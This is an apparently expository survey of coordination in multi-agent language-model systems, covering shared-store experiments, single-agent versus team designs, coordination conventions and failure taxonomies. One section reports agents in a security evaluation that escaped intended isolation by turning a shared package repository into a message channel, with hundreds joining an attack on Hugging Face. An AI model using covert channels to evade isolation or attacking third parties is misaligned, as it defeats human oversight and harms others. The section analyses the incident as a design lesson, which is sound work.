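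Another test removed the prompt's instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. In both versions, runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Joint successes fell from 49 to 1 in the original version and from 47 to 0 in the rebuilt one.

This is because every agent listed the store at its first step, when it was still empty, and its partner typically wrote one step later. With the sentence in the prompt, 99 of 100 agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one listed the store again after their partner's first write. Without the sentence, none did, and the number of runs in which at least one of the pair wrote to the store fell from 50 to 28 in the original version and to 23 in the rebuilt one.

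The sentence had less effect on other models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the number of runs in which an agent read another agent's entry fell from 33 to 11 of 50 in the original version, but the sentence had no clear effect in the rebuilt version. Sonnet rarely read another agent's entry with or without the sentence, because its partners seldom wrote any.

In a further test, each agent's half was already in the store when the run began. Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash then did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, with at least 48 joint successes in 50 runs, so they could find and use a value that was already there. But this test also removed the need to wait and look again, so it doesn't prove that they would succeed in the ordinary version if their partners wrote more.

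Coordination through the environment requires that one agent leave a trace and another check the environment after the trace appears. A designer can't count on either, since one routine sentence in the prompt was enough to change both behaviors. With messages, the recipient doesn't have to check, because the harness delivers them automatically.

### Timing and accidental reads

The original runs were asynchronous and the follow-up used a barrier schedule, but agents read each other's entries about as often under both. GPT-6 Astra agents did so in all 50 runs under each schedule. GPT-5.4 mini agents did so in 33 of 50 runs with the barrier and 26 of 49 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The barrier didn't include a snapshot, so a slow agent could still see what a faster one had written in the same step. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if writes became visible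 only at the next step.

Some reads of another agent's entry were accidents. In an earlier replication, the second researcher wrote new prompts and tasks, and GPT-5 nano seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs. But its agents never listed the store's entries, and they mostly saved their work under names such as "calc" and "temp", which other agents then reused. In 61 of the 76 reads, an agent returned to an entry it had written and found another agent's value there. Excluding these cases leaves only 2 of the 17 runs, and none of the 50 runs ended in joint success. These collisions are the same lost write as in the counter example, but a simple count of reads had included them as coordination. Giving each agent its own set of names would prevent the collisions, and recording which agent wrote each entry would make them easy to detect.

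Coordination also fell in general with the new wording. GPT-6 Astra had 13 joint successes in 50 runs, compared with 48 in the original. The prompts told agents that the other half was "not given in this assignment" and offered storage under names of their own choosing. The reasoning settings also differed, so Abrahamsson and colleagues can't say how much of the drop the wording caused.

Names probably matter a great deal. In the original version, 396 of the 615 reads of another agent's entry used a name from the task text, such as C_A. An agent that finds C_A in the store has good reason to read it, but it couldn't tell from the name "temp2" what an entry held. Termites don't need to agree on names, because they all respond to mud in the same way. Agents instructed by different people may not share names, and the agents in this experiment were also all copies of one model.

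Small software differences could hide coordination completely. With the new prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence or two before its command. The rebuilt software rejected such replies, which spoiled all 50 of the model's runs. When the second researcher later used the original prompts and a more tolerant rule for reading replies, no runs were lost.

### What reading does not show about intent

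The pairs that succeeded signalled and listened through entries instead of messages. But an agent can do either without intending to communicate, and the experiment doesn't show that any agent intended to.

Abrahamsson and colleagues point out that agents wrote about as often when their stores were private as when they were shared, and take this as evidence against intent. When the prompt included the sentence about checking again, a GPT-6 Astra pair wrote in all 50 runs in both conditions. This evidence is weak because the prompts were identical, so agents couldn't tell which condition they were in when they made their first entry. An agent that hoped somebody would read its entry would have written it in both.

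The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Of the 381 paired agents that read another agent's entry in the original version, 21 had mentioned another worker, agent or process. Fourteen of these were Haiku agents, one of which expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in this group mentioned others, and they seem to have treated the missing value as a variable to look up. A model's written reasoning may leave things out, though, so an agent that didn't mention others may still have known they might be there.

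### A shared repository that became a message board

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation deliberately communicated through shared infrastructure. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software through the same package repository, which wasn't designed to separate its users. Some agents noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the very long records, so some details are less certain than the overall picture.

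The case is good evidence that any state agents share can serve as a channel between them, even if no one intended it. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore recommend giving each agent its own storage by default, and recording who wrote what in storage that is meant to be shared. A designer who has written down a visibility relation would need to include caches and temporary folders in it, as well as the files the agents are supposed to work on.

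### A limit that everyone can see

Shared state can give agents facts they lack, but they may not act on those facts. Heng tested this by giving a team a shared budget of at most 20 commands. The task came from TeamBench, a set of tests in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work together. The table shows five runs for each setup, all with the model gpt-6-sol.

| Setup | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
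| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that sees the live count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| Harness refuses further commands after 20 | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

The live count had some effect, since the median had been 70 without it. But most teams still exceeded the limit, and by more than bad timing can explain. Even if all three agents had run a command at the same moment when only one command was left, the total would have been only 22.

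Five runs per setup is a very small sample. Teams that saw the count went over the limit in 4 of 5 runs, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The data show that these teams went over by less, but not whether the count made them any less likely to go over. Under enforcement, no runs went over the limit, and this result doesn't depend on the sample in the same way because the harness refuses the 21st command. There is no sign that enforcement harmed the teams' work, since their average score for partial progress was 0.874, against 0.860 for the ordinary teams.

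Quotas did at least as well, averaging 0.960, but Heng also switched off a check on the verifier's report in those runs, so the scores aren't directly comparable. One advantage of quotas is that no agent needs to know what the others have spent. They work here because a designer can divide the budget in advance, but they wouldn't work for a decision that two agents can't divide, such as which database a project uses.

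An earlier version of Heng's safeguard had no effect because it counted entries in a ledger inside the task, while the limit that mattered was on commands. Teams went on to run between 22 and 67 commands.

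## The view that one agent should do the work

Advocates of a single agent would prevent conflicts between agents, such as two agents choosing incompatible databases for the same project, by using only one. A short proof and a good deal of engineering experience support their view.

### A controller can imitate any team

Suppose two agents follow the local policies π₁ and π₂. Compare them with the central controller of an MPOMDP, which receives both agents' observations and chooses both actions. The controller may use any rule π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂), including the team's own product rule, π₁(a₁ | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂). Under this rule, every sequence of states, observations and actions is exactly as likely as it is with the team, so the expected total reward is the same. That holds for the team's best policies too, and therefore

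V(team) ≤ V(controller)

The controller can often do better, because it can let a₁ depend on h₂. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that agents given each other's observations one step late do at least as well as agents never given them, but no better than the controller.

The size of the gap depends on the task. A standard test is the two-agent tiger problem, which *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) traces to Nair and colleagues in 2003. Two agents face two closed doors, with a tiger behind one. At each step, an agent either opens a door or listens, and an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door restarts the game with the tiger behind a random door. *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth,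 2007) gives the main rewards: +20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, −100 if they open different doors, and −2 if both listen.

Suppose both agents have listened once. Their reports agree 74.5% of the time. When they agree, there is a 97% chance that they are right about where the tiger is, so a controller that receives both reports has both agents open the other door, which earns 17.9 on average. If the reports disagree, it has the agents listen again. Without communication, each agent has only its own report. If each opened the door that seemed safe, they would open different doors 25.5% of the time and earn −12.2 on average, so they do better to keep listening.

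Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the best possible total reward with and without a controller. The gap between the two in their eight-step tiger game persists in longer versions of the game, but it is much smaller in other tasks.

| Task | Steps | Team without communication | Controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | 9 | 15.6 | 53.5 |
| Tiger | 10 | 15.2 | 60.5 |
| Mars exploration | 6 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
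| Firefighting | 3 | −5.74 | −5.72 |

The team earns slightly less in ten steps than in nine, because the agents must act in every step and listening reduces their reward. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* reports a similar drop, from 5.19 in three steps to 4.80 in four.

A single language model only approximates this controller, which reads everything without using any resources, takes several actions in one step and follows the best policy. A model may not have room in its context for everything a team would read, and if it makes one tool call at a time, it needs more steps. But the proof shows that having several agents is never an advantage in itself, so if a team does better than a single agent, the reason must be some limit on the single agent.

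### Splitting the work splits the context

The main practical argument for using one agent is that language-model agents lose information when they divide a task. The best-known version is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published in June 2025 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In its hypothetical example, a lead agent has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine them.

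Yan thinks agents should share full records of what they have done, because copying the user's request to both subagents wouldn't be enough. In a real system, the request has usually emerged over a long conversation, and the lead agent has already made tool calls to decide how to divide the work. Any detail of that history may affect how a subagent should interpret its subtask.

Two subagents that start from the same full history and work in parallel can still produce a bird and a background in different visual styles, because the history doesn't cover what each is doing now. Each subagent makes choices that nobody specified, such as which colours to use, which Yan sums up in the principle that "actions carry implicit decisions". A message channel helps only if an agent notices that it has made a decision worth reporting. The paired programmers who agreed on line numbers but never discussed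 parameter values had the same problem.

Yan's alternative is a single agent that does the whole task in one continuous context. When a task is too long for the context, another model compresses the history into its key events and decisions. Yan concedes that this compression is hard to get right and that task length is still limited.

The Flappy Bird case is invented, and Yan reports no measurements, but a second example comes from practice. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description. A better scheduler or conflict rule would not have prevented these errors, because the two models were already working strictly in turn on one file. By 2025, it was more common for one model to do both steps.

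### Many readers and one writer

Ten months later, Cognition revised its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against having agents write in parallel but reports success with systems in which several agents contribute ideas and only one writes.

This compromise prevents many conflicts. With one writer, the counter can't lose an increment. In the Kubernetes case, the same agent would have repaired the services and created the canary, so it would have known about the repair. Reports from readers can still go out of date while the writer works, but the writer has its own changes in its context.

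Cognition's main example is a review agent that checks Devin's code before a human sees it. On average it finds two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it has not seen the coding agent's context, which seems to contradict the advice to share everything. Yan gives two reasons. A reviewer that sees only the changes has to work out what the code does, and may question an instruction that the coding agent simply followed. Models also tend to reason less well as their contexts grow, and the coding agent may have been working for hours. After the review, the coding agent uses its fuller history to decide which findings to act on.

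These figures show that a second look finds bugs, but not that the reviewer must be a separate agent. Yan doesn't compare the reviewer with a single agent that clears its context and then reviews its own work, or say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms.

A second arrangement let a fast, cheap model consult a stronger one. The results were disappointing at first, because the weaker model didn't know when it needed help or what to ask. The arrangement worked better between two strong models, each better at some kinds of subtask. Cognition found it best for the model seeking help to pass on a copy of its whole context with a broad question such as "what should I do?"

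Cognition also has a manager agent that divides large projects among several Devins. The Devins presumably write code at the same time, so this looks more like several writers with separate areas than one writer. Yan says it took a lot of work. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and assumed the other agents knew things they had never been told. Those agents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team.

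### The case for parallel agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) appeared the day after Cognition's first article. It describes a system that answers research questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A lead agent makes a plan and typically starts three to five subagents, each with its own context. They search in parallel and return condensed findings, which the lead agent uses to write the answer.

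In Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Subtasks like these hardly depend on each other, since knowing who sits on one company's board doesn't help an agent find out who sits on another's. The material may also not fit in one context. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. A single agent whose context has been cut off no longer sees everything the team has seen, so the proof about the controller doesn't apply to it.

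The 90.2% figure doesn't control for token use. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams succeed mainly because they let a system use enough tokens. That supports using teams where one agent can't make good use of more tokens, but it doesn't show how much of the gain a single agent could have achieved with the same number of tokens and a good way of compressing its history.

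Parallel work also saves time. Anthropic says that two changes cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. The lead agent started its subagents in parallel, and each subagent made three or more tool calls at once. But a single agent could also make several tool calls at once.

Early versions of the system had coordination problems. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When subagents were given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact and two to four subagents for a comparison. The lead agent also waits until every subagent in a group has finished, so it can't correct one that is going wrong.

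Permissions are another reason to use several agents. A single agent needs access to everything the task involves, but in a team, the agent that reads unfamiliar web pages need not be able to change files or send email. If a page contains hostile instructions, that agent can't carry them out, though it may still pass them on in its report. Sometimes no single agent is allowed to see all the records, for example when they belong to different departments, which rules out a controller that has every observation.

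The two companies disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic wrote that tasks were poorly suited to teams of agents if they had many dependencies or required every agent to have the same context, and that most coding had fewer parallel parts than research. Its subagents mostly read, and one lead agent combines their findings. Yan mentions later demonstrations in which large numbers of agents built a web browser of 200,000 lines and a C compiler of 100,000 lines, but points out that such projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

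### Teams and single agents at equal compute

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, ask when a team beats one agent that has the whole team's compute. In their main model, every agent answers the same yes-or-no question. Agents send their answers up a tree, and at each branching point a majority vote decides what goes further up. An agent's bias μ measures how far it is above chance, so that it is right with probability (1 + μ)/2. The model makes four assumptions:

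- Compute: an agent with compute x has bias k·xᵝ, as long as its answers are only slightly better than chance. A small β means that extra compute helps a single agent little.
- Message loss: a message of m tokens reduces the bias by a factor γ(m), which is at most 1 and usually rises with m.
- Shared errors: with probability ρ, the agents at a branching point are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise their errors are independent.
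- Limited fan-in: all the messages that one agent reads must fit in its context window.

Take groups of three. If the votes are independent and the bias is small, a majority vote multiplies it by about 1.5. If all three votes are the same, voting adds nothing. Assuming that the shared errors affect the votes as they arrive, each level of the tree therefore multiplies the bias by about

α = γ · [ρ + 1.5 · (1 − ρ)]

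With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, α is 1.26, and a tree of 81 agents that are each right 52% of the time is right about 55% of the time. With γ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, α is 0.96, and the tree does slightly worse than a single agent. The phase transition in the title occurs at α = 1. Additional levels strengthen a weak signal until it saturates when α is above 1, and gradually erase it when α is below 1.

Beating one weak member isn't enough, because a single agent could have had the whole budget B. Each new level triples the number of agents N and multiplies the bias by α, so the bias grows as Nˢ, where s = ln α / ln 3. If we ignore the compute that messages use, each agent gets B/N, and the team's bias is

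k · (B/N)ᵝ · Nˢ = k · Bᵝ · Nˢ⁻ᵝ

This increases with N exactly when s > β. In the example with α = 1.26, s is 0.21, so the team outperforms a single agent only if doubling that agent's compute would raise its bias by less than about 16%. With perfect messages and independent errors, the threshold would be 29%.

The tree is used because the context window limits how much one agent can read. Liu and colleagues show that an agent able to read every message would be at least as well informed as any hierarchy. A window of 200,000 tokens has room for 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each, so many practical teams wouldn't need a second level.

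The condition s > β is exact only within the model, which the paper tested in simulations built on the same assumptions. Applying it to a real team requires first measuring β, γ and ρ for that team's task. The model also describes agents that vote on one question. Anthropic's subagents each look for something different, and the formula doesn't include the benefit of a wider search.

### Specialists who send short reports

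*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models divided information. Each specialist reads one source and sends the coordinator one message from a limited set. The coordinator must either produce a plan that works or correctly say that none exists. It may go back to the sources, but doing so incurs a penalty. In the model, reports are accurate and the sources don't change in the meantime.

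Let H be everything the coordinator has been told or has read. Its probability of failure is

V(H) + e(H)

where V(H) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. More reasoning, or a reviewer who sees only the same reports, can reduce e(H) but never V(H), which falls only when the coordinator reads something new. The coordinator can stop with a guaranteed answer exactly when some answer is correct in every situation consistent with H. This is the condition in Heng's observation-aliasing theorem, applied here to whole plans.

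In one example, a service centre has twelve appointments and staff for eleven, so it needs one outside provider. Each appointment's record lists the outside providers who could take it. Twelve specialists each read one record and can only answer yes or no. They could report whether one particular provider is available. A yes then completes the plan, but if all twelve say no, the coordinator may have to read all twelve records in case they list somebody else. The specialists could instead report whether any provider is available, which is equally short and accurate. After a yes, the coordinator must read one record to find the name, but twelve noes prove that no plan exists.

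Ao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of allocation problems, each specialist needs only one of these two kinds of report. The best arrangement may give identical specialists different instructions. They also show that reports chosen to complete as many plans as possible at once can make the remaining cases arbitrarily more expensive than necessary. An exhaustive search of 207,632 report designs for small problems found the optima the theory predicts.

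Another result concerns two providers who must offer the same time slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, each provider has one, and each specialist's report can hold one digit. If both specialists report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks, each of which asks one provider about one slot. If one specialist reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot fits both reports, and two checks are always enough. Reporting different digits is therefore better in the worst case. But if all slots are equally likely and the providers' slots are independent, it needs 1.1 checks on average, compared with about 0.64 when both specialists report the first digit, because the first digits usually differ and the coordinator then knows without checking that the slots don't match.

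In this model, a single agent that could read every source would have V(H) = 0 from the start. A team can also reach V(H) = 0 if its coordinator can reread the sources, so dividing the information only adds extra reading. If the coordinator can't reread them, the loss from dividing the information may be permanent. This is a reason for subagents to report where they found something as well as what they found.

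The assumption that sources don't change fails for the counter example and most shared code, where another agent's write can make a report out of date before the coordinator uses it. A team with one writer can make the assumption hold for its own files if the writer waits for the reports and finishes its plan before changing anything.

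## Why coordination fails even when the model is complete

Several agents that act at once can have complete rules and accurate information and still choose actions that don't fit together, a problem that a team with only one writer avoids. The camps disagree partly because those who want explicit rules blame such failures on a gap in the specification, while those who want messages or traces blame missing information. A third explanation is that the agents never settled on one joint action.

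### A test for each explanation

Each explanation suggests a remedy, so we can test it by applying that remedy and changing nothing else.

- Missing rule: write the rule down and have the harness follow it. This would have prevented the canary with the wrong image, for example, because a rule that makes every run match some serial order excludes that outcome.
- Missing fact: show the agents the fact. In Heng's tasks with a hidden event, the model went from about one third correct to all correct once it could see the event.
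- Missing convention: tell the agents which of several equally good joint actions to pick, and leave the rules and the information as they are.

Some failures can be fixed in more than one way. The lost increment goes away if the harness checks versions, if it notifies agent 2 of agent 1's write, or if both agents know that agent 2 waits until the file holds 1. The tests therefore show which remedies are enough, but a failure may have no single cause. To show that the third explanation is necessary, we need a failure that remains when every rule is written down and every fact is visible.

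### Boutilier's coordination problem

Boutilier studied coordination failures in the multi-agent MDP, where all agents see the full state and share one reward. In the simplest case, two agents each go left or right. They score 1 if both go the same way and 0 otherwise, and both know this. The best joint actions are (left, left) and (right, right), and nothing in the model favours either. If each agent chooses independently and with equal probability, they match half the time.

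With n agents and k options, the first agent can choose anything, and each of the others matches it with probability 1/k:

P(all match) = (1/k)ⁿ⁻¹ = k¹⁻ⁿ

If five agents each choose between two options independently and with equal probability, they all make the same choice 1 time in 16. A shared preference helps, but even if each agent goes left with probability 0.9, all five match only 59% of the time.

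*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* considers two kinds of remedy. A designer can impose a convention, also called a social law, such as a rule that everyone goes left. Or the agents can learn one, for example by choosing at random until they match and then repeating the choice that worked. On average, two agents with two options need two rounds to match this way, and five agents need 16.

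An unsolved coordination problem also makes it harder to plan ahead, because the value of reaching it depends on whether the agents will match. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world, so that agents can decide whether to face a coordination problem or avoid it. Suppose the two agents haven't matched yet and also have a safe option worth 0.6 per round. With one round left, they should take it, because choosing left or right is worth only 0.5 on average. With two rounds left, they should try to match first. They have an even chance of matching at once and earning 2 over both rounds, and otherwise they take the safe 0.6 in the second round. That averages 1.3, compared with 1.2 for playing safe twice. A planner that assumed the agents always match would value the two rounds at 2.

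### When identical agents must act differently

Now suppose the reward is reversed, so that the agents score 1 only if they go different ways. If they are copies of one model with the same deterministic policy π and the same history h, both choose π(h) and go the same way. They therefore always fail, however good π is at reasoning, although they would always have succeeded in the original game.

Randomness helps only partly. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if n agents draw independently from the same distribution over k options, the probability that all of them choose differently is at most

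(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k) … (1 − (n−1)/k)

When identical agents choose independently, the chance that they all pick different options is at most one half for two agents with two options, and at most 3.8% for five agents dividing five tasks among themselves. This limit holds for every model and every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

An agent index can help two identical agents choose different actions, but only if each agent sees its own index, so that the policy becomes π(h, i), and both use the same rule for turning indices into actions. Writing A₁ and A₂ in the model isn't enough, because the agents may not know about the subscripts. One possible rule is "agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right." If agent 1 follows this rule while agent 2 follows the opposite one, both go left.

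Defenders of the joint model can reply that its solution already contains the rule. A joint policy can treat the agents differently, so π₁ can send one agent left and π₂ can send the other right. A planner that computes an optimal joint policy and gives each agent its part has chosen a convention for them, and the agents don't need to know their numbers.

The reply is correct if there is one planner. But the reversed game has two optimal joint policies, (left, right) and (right, left), and the model doesn't specify which to use. If each agent solves the model separately, agent 1 may find the first policy and agent 2 the second. Each then plays its part of an optimal joint policy, but both go left. The convention is therefore part of a solution to the model, and a complete model doesn't ensure that separate agents find the same solution.

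### Optimal policies that don't fit together

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes an experiment that comes close to this situation. Its Cat & Dog game has two players, Alice and Bob, with a wall between them. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and has four options:

- End the game for a reward of 1.
- Remove the wall, which costs 5 and lets Bob see the animal.
- Turn on a light on Bob's side, for free.
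- Leave the light off, for free.

Bob then either guesses the animal or declines to guess. The team earns 10 if he guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and earns 0.5 if he declines.

If both players take "on" to mean cat, they always earn 10, and they do equally well if both take it to mean dog. Players who haven't agreed on a code can remove the wall, which reduces their reward by 5 and leaves them with 5. Suppose they use the same code with probability p, and Bob always guesses. A wrong guess loses 10, so signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than removing the wall earns only if p is above 0.75.

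Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote programs that play both roles, Alice and Bob. The Alice from one program was then paired with the Bob from another. A game counts as a failure if its total reward is 0 or less.

| Where Alice and Bob come from | Average reward | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same program | 9.75 | 0% |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 37% |
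| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 51% |

Nearly every program played optimally or close to it when paired with a copy of itself. Pairs of programs by different models averaged close to 0, the score expected from picking one of the two codes at random. The average for two programs by the same model is less certain because it rests on only three pairs per model, and the models ranged from −7.5 for Claude to 10 for Gemini 3 Pro.

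The programs often chose a code by ordering the words, but didn't agree on the order. Some listed cat before dog and on before off, so they paired cat with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired cat with "off". Alphabetical order would not always settle this either, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Removing the wall to reveal the animal would prevent the failure but reduce the payoff by 5. A code agreed in advance would also prevent it, without reducing the payoff.

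### Copies of one model

Models also played directly, choosing one action at a time. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9% of games, while copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and failed in 53%. Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "on" to mean cat, so its copies succeeded together. But in a recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 used opposite codes, each describing its own as natural.

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance made coordination worse, even though Alice could then have asked herself how she would read the light. As Alice, the model removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this information and in about 5% with it. When told, it otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Alice and Bob also have different roles and observations, so even a deterministic model needn't choose the same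 code in both positions.

Newer models don't reliably avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials at high reasoning effort, but in none at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% of trials even at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Giving every agent the same short instruction solved this particular game. The instruction was to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary code or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. In a test with four models, every pairing then scored exactly 5 in all five of its games. The instruction is itself a convention, because it leads every agent to the same safe choice.

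That convention lowers performance in other games. In a ten-round version of a similar game, agents could work out a code as they went along. Without the instruction, copies of Grok averaged 96 points and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both played safe in every round and averaged 50. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, so one should wait while the other crosses. Either could wait, so the agents have to make an arbitrary choice, which the instruction forbids. With the instruction, Grok's agents stopped breaking the bridge, but each often waited for the other, and they failed in 30% of 50 games, up from 14%.

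### A label and a rule for using it

Yuan and colleagues tested whether identical agents need a visible label, a shared rule, or both. In their environment, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets. They choose at the same time and can't exchange messages. An agent takes a "Competitive" target only if the other agent doesn't select it in the same step, while a "Cooperative" target requires both to select it at once. Each agent sees the whole scene, and the prompt may give it a public label such as Leader or Follower.

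Theory of Scene is an instruction added to every agent's prompt. It has each agent work out whether a target needs everyone or only one agent, put the targets in an order the others could also derive, and take the part its label indicates. The table shows how often two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed the Competitive tasks at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the output.

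| | No label | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Theory of Scene | 0.7% | 92.7% with "A0" and "A1"; 100% with "Leader" and "Follower" |

The ordinary prompt was tested in one of the three scenarios and Theory of Scene in all of them, but that can hardly explain differences this large. Neither a label nor a rule helped on its own. In the Cooperative tasks, though, agents with the Theory of Scene instruction succeeded every time even without labels, because they only had to do the same thing as each other.

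Yuan and colleagues give every agent the same instructions for deriving a division of labour. Those instructions are a convention, even though the division itself is, as they say, not predefined, and nobody tells the Leader in advance to take the red ball. The result is therefore good evidence that supplying a convention can remove a failure when nothing else is missing.

### Matching and separating with the same agents

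A team may have to do both in one task. The next table shows the percentage of episodes completed at temperature 0.7, with labels for all agents. "Mixed" tasks contain both kinds of target.

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reasoning and acting | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Avoiding arbitrary conventions | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Predicting the other agent | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
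| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 |

The Competitive tasks are easier than these figures suggest. Two agents picking at random among the remaining targets would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. The models do worse because their choices are too similar. Random agents would almost never complete a Cooperative task, though, so Theory of Scene's achievement is handling both kinds of task.

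Two agents can still collide when each predicts what the other will do. Suppose both would naturally pick the red ball. Each predicts that the other will take red and switches to blue, so they collide on blue. Agents using this method predicted their partner's choice correctly about 30% of the time in Competitive tasks and more than 90% of the time in Cooperative ones.

No fixed amount of difference between the two agents guarantees success on both Cooperative and Competitive targets. Let δ measure how much their probabilities of choosing each target differ, from 0 if the probabilities are identical to 1 if the agents never choose the same target. The probability that both choose the same target is at most 1 − δ. Certain success on a Cooperative target therefore requires δ = 0, while certain success on Competitive targets requires δ = 1.

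In one experiment, the second agent saw the target list in reverse order. Ordinary agents' success rose from 40.7% to 94.7% in Competitive tasks and fell from 96.7% to 0% in Cooperative ones. The different lists acted as an accidental index, which helped agents separate but prevented them from meeting. Theory of Scene still completed 99.3% of Competitive tasks and 93.3% of Cooperative ones, probably because agents could sort the targets by name, but its success in Mixed tasks fell to 83.3%.

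Theory of Scene also worked when the two agents used different models. The pair completed every task with Gemma-4-26B as the second agent, and 98.2% with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B. Both agents had the same instruction in these tests, so the results don't show how well an agent would do with a partner that follows a different convention.

Agents can also coordinate perfectly on a bad action. In a simulation where five agents harvest a shared resource, Theory of Scene teams kept the resource alive for 85% of the rounds on average, compared with 59% for the next best method. When their resource collapsed, it was typically because the agents had divided the entire stock among themselves in one round, instead of only the half that could grow back.

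### Failures in recorded runs

Games like these isolate one cause, but ordinary teams can fail for many reasons. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks for building teams of language models. Its taxonomy of failures, MAST, is based on a close analysis of 150 runs. Human annotators agreed well on the labels (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model then labelled the full set of 1,642 runs.

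MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of just over 200 runs, specification issues made up 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and verification issues 21.3%. These figures appear to come from an earlier version of MAST, and *Maat* (2026) reports that the percentages have changed between revisions, so they are only a rough guide.

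The categories don't correspond to the three tests. "Specification issues", for instance, includes cases where an agent disobeys a clear specification. The table below sorts the 14 modes by the remedy that seems most likely to work, judging by each mode's definition.

| Remedy | Failure modes |
| --- | --- |
| Write down a rule | Not knowing when to stop; stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification |
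| Reveal a fact | Losing the conversation history; restarting the conversation; withholding information; not asking for clarification; repeating finished steps |
| Supply a convention | None |
| None of the three | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; drifting off the task; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning; incorrect verification |

Some of these placements could be wrong for a particular run. An agent may stop too early because nobody defined when the work was finished, or it may do so despite a clear definition. Distinguishing the two would require rerunning the task with a clear definition in place.

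No MAST mode describes agents that choose incompatible but equally good options, probably because of the kind of system Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes those systems as sharing an orchestrator (a component that directs the agents) and a workspace. An orchestrator that assigns roles and turns supplies many conventions, so the missing category doesn't show that such failures are rare among independent agents. The same paper finds that three MAST modes (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. It also adds failures that MAST lacks, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

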